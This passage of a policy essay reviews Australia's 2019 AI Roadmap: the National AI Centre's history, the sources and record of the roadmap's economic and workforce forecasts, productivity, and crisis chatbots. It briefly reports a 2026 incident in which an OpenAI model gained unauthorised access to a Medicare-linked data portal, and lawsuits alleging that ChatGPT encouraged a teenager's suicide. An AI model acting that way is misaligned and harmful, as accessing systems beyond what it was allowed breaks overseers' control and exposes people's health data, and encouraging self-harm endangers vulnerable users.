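Labor won the May 2022 election and kept the centre. According to SmartCompany (2024), the 2023 Budget set aside $102.2 million over five years to help businesses use quantum technology and AI, and part of this money extended the centre. In 2024 the Government also set up AI Adopt Centres to help small and medium-sized firms use AI safely, much the same job the previous government had planned for the capability centres.

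The 2021 measures are hard to judge by their results because the plan set few targets. It included a timetable, which the roadmap lacked, and a promise to report progress each year "where possible". But one of its signs of success was that "there is a skilled AI talent pool in Australia". Australia arguably already had one in 2019, with 6,600 specialists by the roadmap's count.

The centre left CSIRO on 1 July 2024, according to CSIRO's *The National AI Centre has moved*. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Budget 2024-25* says that bringing it into the department would make it the government's "flagship organisation for engaging with industry". With the move, the centre and a new AI advisory body received $21.6 million between them. The department spread this over five years, while iTnews' *Government tables $40m for "safe and responsible" AI* (2024) gives four. Information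 Age's *Profound disappointment over budget's AI funding* (2024) dates the wider $39.9 million AI package from 2023–24, so the two figures may differ only in which year they count first.

The move separated the centre from the organisation that wrote the roadmap. It also confirmed that the centre worked mainly with industry. Its first director, Stela Solar, had run AI sales strategy at Microsoft. Lee Hickin, the Government's choice to lead the centre after the move, had spent 18 years at the same company, according to iTnews' *"Reshaped" National AI Centre to be run by ex-Microsoft Australia CTO*. The Government later abandoned the advisory body, which would have brought in independent views from universities and civil society and was closer to the ACOLA proposal.

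From late 2025 the Government gave its new work on AI to other bodies. Industry minister Tim Ayres announced an AI Safety Institute shortly before the National AI Plan came out that December. Dudley-Nicholson (2025), in *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards*, reported that the institute would coordinate the response to new AI technologies and advise the government when laws needed to change. The institute's budget was the same size as the entire 2018 AI package. The National AI Plan left much of the responsibility for safe use with businesses.

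The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet took on a larger role in 2026, when it gained an Office of AI on 15 July. According to the department's *Office of AI*, the office's task is to coordinate government agencies and design a national AI standard in law. The standard will include energy and water requirements for large data centres and copyright protection for Australian creators. The safety institute was also in place by then, since the Prime Minister of Australia's *AI in Australia's interests* refers to its "recent establishment".

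Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy, is one of the ministers working with the new office, Computer Weekly reported. He founded AlphaBeta, so he is almost certainly the "Charlton A" in the roadmap's author list. His career gives the roadmap a personal link to current policy, but it is not evidence that the roadmap shaped that policy. The government he joined is also led by a different party from the one in power when the roadmap was published.

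In November 2026 the Government reversed part of the National AI Plan. Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese promised a regulator for companies developing the most advanced models. These companies will have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and report incidents quickly, or face significant penalties. The promise followed a June incident in which an OpenAI model gained unauthorised access to a data portal linked to Medicare, the public health insurance system. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026) also describes wider unease after a series of hacking incidents involving AI companies.

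The National AI Centre was the largest new institution in the 2021 plan. Five years later, the Government had assigned safety advice to the institute, coordination between agencies to the Office of AI, and enforcement to the planned regulator. That presumably leaves the centre with the narrower job it was given in 2024, which is to help businesses use AI.

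## Were the forecasts sound, and how have they held up?

Hajkowicz and colleagues took most of the roadmap's forecasts from other organisations, and the best-known figure for Australia covers far more than AI. The easiest of the borrowed forecasts to check, for the number of technology workers, was much too low. The low end of the roadmap's own range for AI specialist workers in 2030 looks likely to be reached, but the high end is unproven.

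### The $315 billion

The main economic figure for Australia comes from AlphaBeta's *Digital Innovation* (2018), which Data61 commissioned. It covers all digital technology, including ordinary software, computers and communications equipment, and gives no separate figure for AI.

AlphaBeta added up four benefits: extra output from investment in digital equipment, productivity gains from reorganising work around it, the output of domestic digital industries, and digital exports. Between 2000 and 2018 these came to 7.4% of GDP in Australia and 11.2% across advanced economies. AlphaBeta then assumed that Australia would gradually close the gap by 2028. It added up the extra GDP over those ten years and discounted it at 10% a year, so a dollar earned in the tenth year counted as about 39 cents.

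The $315 billion is therefore a ten-year total in present-day value. If the annual gain grew by the same amount each year, it would be about $11 billion in the first year and $108 billion in the tenth. The $315 billion is also a gross figure, because AlphaBeta did not subtract the older economic activity that digital technology would displace.

Above all, the figure is a scenario. AlphaBeta calculated what Australia would gain by catching up with its peers, and warned that the country might not manage it. The roadmap presents the figure as what digital technologies were "potentially worth" and doesn't mention catching up. It also dates the figure inconsistently, giving "by 2028" in most places but 2020 to 2030 in a passage on careers. The first matches AlphaBeta's method, and the second looks like a mistake.

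Hajkowicz and colleagues listed the estimate among several studies that supported their case. They named both organisations, but the support was not independent, because Data61 had paid for the estimate and AlphaBeta was co-writing the roadmap. The 2018 report probably influenced the choice of specialisations too. Five of its eight "high-potential opportunities" (precision healthcare, digital agriculture, urban management, security for physical infrastructure, and mineral exploration and production) fall within the roadmap's three areas. It also gave market estimates for natural resources, which the roadmap lacked. AlphaBeta valued the Asia-Pacific market in 2028 at $10 billion to $25 billion a year for digital agriculture and $5 billion to $15 billion a year for exploration and production.

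Australia has shown little sign of catching up. Information Age's *Australia's tech workforce shrinks for first time* reports a Deloitte Access Economics estimate that the technology industry contributed $142 billion to the economy in 2024–25. The roadmap cited $122 billion, from another AlphaBeta study. The definitions may differ, but growth of 16% in about six years, before adjusting for inflation, is slow for an industry that was supposed to be closing a gap. Deloitte also thought Australia would need another $13 billion a year in private AI investment to match the levels in countries such as the United States, Israel and Singapore, relative to the size of each economy.

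### Two figures for the world economy

The roadmap cites *Sizing the prize*, a PwC study, for the $22.17 trillion. PwC's figure was US$15.7 trillion, so the roadmap's number is presumably a conversion at about 71 US cents to the Australian dollar. The conversion made a rough estimate look more precise than it was.

Larry Marshall's foreword gives $13 trillion for the same year, 2030, without a source. The figure almost certainly comes from McKinsey, which published an estimate of about US$13 trillion in 2018. If so, the foreword left it in US dollars, although the roadmap's sums are supposed to be in Australian dollars. Converted, it would have been about A$18 trillion. The two forecasts for 2030 are therefore separate estimates by different consultancies, in different currencies. Neither can be tested yet, and neither shows how much of the gain Australia might get.

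### How a range became "up to 161,000"

The AI Roadmap made its own workforce forecast of 32,000 to 161,000 specialists by 2030. It classed only 5,200 of the job advertisements it searched, about 0.13%, as closely related to AI, and cross-referenced these with other datasets to produce the forecast.

The top of that range is five times the bottom. Hajkowicz and colleagues reasonably explained that nobody knew how far the science would advance or how widely industry would adopt it. But they did not say what assumptions they used for either end, or which end they thought more likely.

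The roadmap's own list of quick facts is less cautious, putting Australian industry's need at "up to 161,000 new specialist AI workers". This wrongly describes the total workforce required as new workers, but the error is small because the existing 6,600 specialists were only 4% of 161,000. Omitting the lower end of the range matters much more, because a reader can't tell that the authors thought 32,000 might be enough. The ACS article repeated "up to 161,000" in its opening sentence, and the AI Action Plan later used only the top figure.

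The Tech Council of Australia, an industry lobby group, went further in *Meeting the AI Skills Boom* (2024). It took 161,000 as the number of technical AI jobs and used the existing ratio of technical to non-technical jobs to add 39,000 in fields such as sales, law and human resources, for a total of 200,000. The report's headline is that AI "could create up to 200,000 jobs", but elsewhere the report describes demand "expected by 2030". The report, sponsored by Microsoft, LinkedIn and Workday, recommended faster skilled migration and more retraining. Its case for these policies relies on the most optimistic end of a very uncertain forecast, though the policies may still be good ones.

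### How many AI specialists are there now?

To grow from 6,600 workers to 32,000 in 11 years, the workforce would have to expand by about 15% a year, since (32,000 ÷ 6,600)^(1/11) is roughly 1.15. Reaching 161,000 would require 34% a year. Steady growth at these rates would produce the following numbers of workers.

| Year | Path to 32,000 | Path to 161,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 6,600 | 6,600 |
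| 2023 | 11,700 | 21,100 |
| 2026 | 18,000 | 50,400 |
| 2030 | 32,000 | 161,000 |

Neither path looks absurd compared with earlier growth. The AI Roadmap estimated that the workforce had grown by 59% a year between 2014 and 2019, so even the higher path assumed a marked slowdown.

The Tech Council of Australia estimated that the country already had 27,000 technical AI workers in 2023, which is above the higher path. If that is right, growth of only 2.5% a year would bring the total to 32,000 by 2030. But the council made its estimate by extending the roadmap's 2019 figure with LinkedIn data on the share of members who had AI skills or worked in AI jobs, so any error in the roadmap's figure carries over. The LinkedIn data could also overstate growth if people added AI skills to their profiles because the skills had become fashionable, without changing jobs.

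Job advertisements show slower growth. Bratanova, Hajkowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Australia's artificial intelligence ecosystem*, counted 2,027 advertisements asking for AI skills in 2015 and 10,634 in 2024. The number grew by about 20% a year, which is between the two paths. It rose sharply in 2021, then declined gradually from 2022 along with vacancies in general. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a workforce that quadrupled between 2019 and 2023.

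Advertisements then rose from 20,000 in 2024 to 41,000 in 2025, according to PwC's *Demand for AI skilled workers doubles, human skills set top talent apart* (2026). PwC's 2024 figure is nearly twice that of Bratanova and colleagues, even though both used data from the same company, Lightcast. Much of the difference is probably due to how they defined AI jobs. Bratanova and colleagues counted advertisements containing at least one term from their list of AI keywords, while PwC counted jobs that involve using AI tools as well as jobs building them. PwC's *Two futures for Australian jobs in an AI era* (2026) reports growth of more than 80% during 2025 for specialists with advanced skills such as machine learning.

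Job advertisements measure hiring, not the number of people employed. An employer may advertise a job twice, or retrain a programmer without advertising. Still, with 20% annual growth up to 2024 and a very strong 2025, Australia has probably passed the 18,000 workers that the lower path implies for 2026. There isn't enough evidence to tell whether it has close to 50,000.

The AI Roadmap also forecast that AI jobs would spread beyond Sydney and Melbourne, whose share it put at 89% in 2015 and 75% in 2018. The work is still very concentrated. In 2024, inner Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane and Perth had 64% of advertised AI jobs, and 100 employers placed 58% of the advertisements.

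### The forecasts that have fallen due

The forecast of 758,700 technology workers by 2023 came from Deloitte Access Economics' *ACS Australia’s Digital Pulse* (2018). Deloitte Access Economics' *Australia’s Digital Pulse* (2020) counted 772,100 in 2019, so Australia had passed the 2023 forecast in the year the roadmap came out. The forecast assumed about 20,000 extra workers a year, but the increase in 2019 alone was about 49,000. The roadmap also dates the starting figure, 663,100, to 2017 in one chapter and 2018 in another.

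Official figures confirm that the forecast was too low. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Digital Technology Jobs Update* (2026), a briefing for ministers, puts the number of technology-related jobs at 903,986 in August 2022 and 999,053 in February 2026. The department's broad definition includes accountants, sales staff and other non-technical employees of technology companies. Without them, the 2026 figure is about 870,000, still well above the forecast.

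Growth has been less steady recently. Information Age reports that the Deloitte series fell by 0.3% in 2025, to about 967,000, its first recorded drop. The department's projections vary greatly with the period they are based on. The Government wants 1.2 million technology jobs by 2030. When officials projected forward from the average of the last eight quarters, they found the country would miss the target by about 71,000, but when they used the last four quarters, they found it would reach the target by May 2027. The AI Roadmap looked 11 years ahead in a much smaller and newer occupation.

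Nobody can properly check the World Economic Forum's forecast of a net gain of 58 million jobs worldwide by 2022, because the pandemic disrupted employment in the middle of the period and statistical agencies do not record whether AI created or displaced a job. The AI Roadmap also attributed the whole gain to AI, although the forum was describing a wider shift of work from people to machines.

According to Information Age, an Australian government report found in 2026 that AI had not caused widespread job losses. That is reassuring about the first few years, but it does not establish the net gain in jobs that Andrews and Hajkowicz promised at the launch. Several companies have named AI as a factor in layoffs, including WiseTech and Afterpay, which the roadmap had listed among successful Australian technology companies investing heavily in AI.

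### Productivity

The largest hope for AI in the roadmap was that it would return advanced economies to stronger growth. So far it hasn't done so in Australia. Labour productivity rose early in the pandemic but had fallen back to roughly its earlier level by mid-2023. In June 2024 the Tech Council of Australia still described productivity growth as stagnant and suggested that AI might revive it.

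This is consistent with the roadmap, which put major productivity gains in the third of its four stages. Electricity, the roadmap's main comparison for AI, also took decades to change how factories worked. But the likely gain looks modest. In 2025 the Productivity Commission, the Government's independent economic adviser, estimated that AI would raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over ten years, though it stressed the uncertainty. That is roughly 0.4 percentage points a year, which would be valuable but would not undo the long slowdown in GDP growth that the roadmap described.

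Industry estimates are much higher. The Tech Council cites a gain of up to $115 billion a year from generative AI, mostly from productivity, if businesses adopt it quickly. PwC found that turnover per employee grew by 33.5% between 2018 and 2025 at companies worldwide in the sectors most exposed to AI, compared with 24.0% in the least exposed sectors. The gap had been only 3.1 percentage points in 2022.

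PwC's result is consistent with AI raising productivity, but it is weak evidence. Turnover per employee can also rise because prices rise or because a company contracts work out. PwC also classified companies by sector and did not measure how much AI each one used. It rated insurance as highly exposed to AI and mining as barely exposed, although the roadmap had described the Pilbara's driverless trucks as one of Australia's most advanced uses of AI. PwC's measure mainly reflects what AI can do in offices, so it may miss productivity gains from uses such as driverless trucks.

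### Did the specialisations become export industries?

The evidence suggests that Australia uses AI in the roadmap's three areas but has not yet built large export industries there. Bratanova and colleagues found 412 listed companies involved in AI, 20% of them in energy, raw materials and utilities and 19% in healthcare, and described them mainly as adopters of AI. The 1,121 private companies in the study did more of the development, but 44% of them worked on business processes and 31% on IT infrastructure, neither of which the roadmap had chosen as a specialisation.

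Australian AI research doesn't match the roadmap's priorities very closely either. On a measure of how intensively Australian researchers in each field used AI, with the world average set at 1, veterinary science scored 1.80, arts and humanities 1.70 and dentistry 1.50. Engineering and environmental science, both central to the roadmap, were close to average. Medicine did produce 16% of Australia's AI publications, so health, at least, was a large field.

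Pay follows a similar pattern. PwC found that Australian employers offered 59% more for AI skills in technology, media and telecommunications, but only 12% more in health and 8% more in energy, utilities and resources. A low premium might mean that mining companies already pay well, but it is not evidence that these sectors are competing hardest for AI talent.

Exports are harder to judge because nobody seems to publish a figure for AI. Information Age puts all Australian technology exports at $12 billion in 2024–25, up 13% in a year. AlphaBeta had valued the regional market for its eight opportunities at $85 billion to $155 billion by 2028. That was the size of the market, not a forecast of Australian sales, but the two are easy to confuse in the roadmap's sections on exports.

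### Driverless cars and chatbots

The roadmap was fairly cautious about driverless cars, stating that a car able to drive itself in all conditions would need scientific breakthroughs that had not yet happened. By 2025 Waymo, Google's sister company, was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, but only within defined areas. The roadmap was right that the general problem was difficult, but it did not allow for a company building a business before solving it.

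The AI Roadmap was much too optimistic about chatbots for people in distress. Its example was a service that Lifeline, an Australian crisis charity, launched on Twitter in 2017 to start conversations with people at risk and direct them to human help. It predicted that such systems would play "an increasingly important role in reducing depression and suicide risk", and praised them for always being available. It said that chatbots could not replace counsellors, but did not consider that a chatbot might make somebody's distress worse.

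In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old Californian sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide, and other families later brought similar cases. The allegations concern a general-purpose product without Lifeline's staff behind it. The roadmap correctly predicted that people would confide in machines and that the conversations would become more realistic. It counted constant availability and realism as advantages, but they are also part of what makes a harmful conversation dangerous.

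### General-purpose models and Hajkowicz's later work

The larger surprise was that one language model could answer questions, write software, summarise documents and advise a business. The roadmap lists human language technologies as one of eight scientific domains of AI, alongside robotics and computer vision, and most of its examples are systems built for a single job. None of its forecasts depends on a general-purpose model. In hindsight this is a large omission, but it was understandable in 2019, three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

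It affects the workforce forecast in particular. Hajkowicz and colleagues expected a growing need for people who could build AI systems, and saw programmers as prime candidates for retraining. But a company can now adopt AI by subscribing to someone else's model, and PwC lists software developers among the occupations in which AI is taking over the more expert tasks. Yet demand for them hasn't collapsed. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources recorded 5,660 more software and applications programmers in the February 2026 quarter, the largest increase of any technology occupation.

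Hajkowicz himself later revised much of the roadmap's picture. As joint first author of a 2025 study for the National AI Centre, he helped describe Australia as a developed "AI-taker" and a developing "AI-maker", with many businesses relying on foreign foundation models, the large general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The study listed a few Australian models, including ones that generate images, conduct job interviews and read X-rays. This is more modest than the roadmap's account in 2019, when 84% of the AI start-ups surveyed for it said they were adapting or developing novel algorithms.

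Bratanova and colleagues also found that Australia had a serious weakness in turning research into products. It produced 2.3% of the world's AI publications between 2015 and 2024 but only 0.18% of its AI patents, or one patent for every 23 publications. This ratio probably exaggerates the problem, because their most common search term was "logistic regression", a standard statistical method that many researchers would not call AI, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it. Australia's share of AI publications also fell from 2.6% to 1.9% as other countries expanded faster.

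Like the roadmap, the study advised Australia to apply AI to industries in which it was already strong, and not to compete directly with the global giants in general-purpose AI. But the study described specialisation as emerging "organically" from existing industries, whereas the roadmap had recommended planning it.
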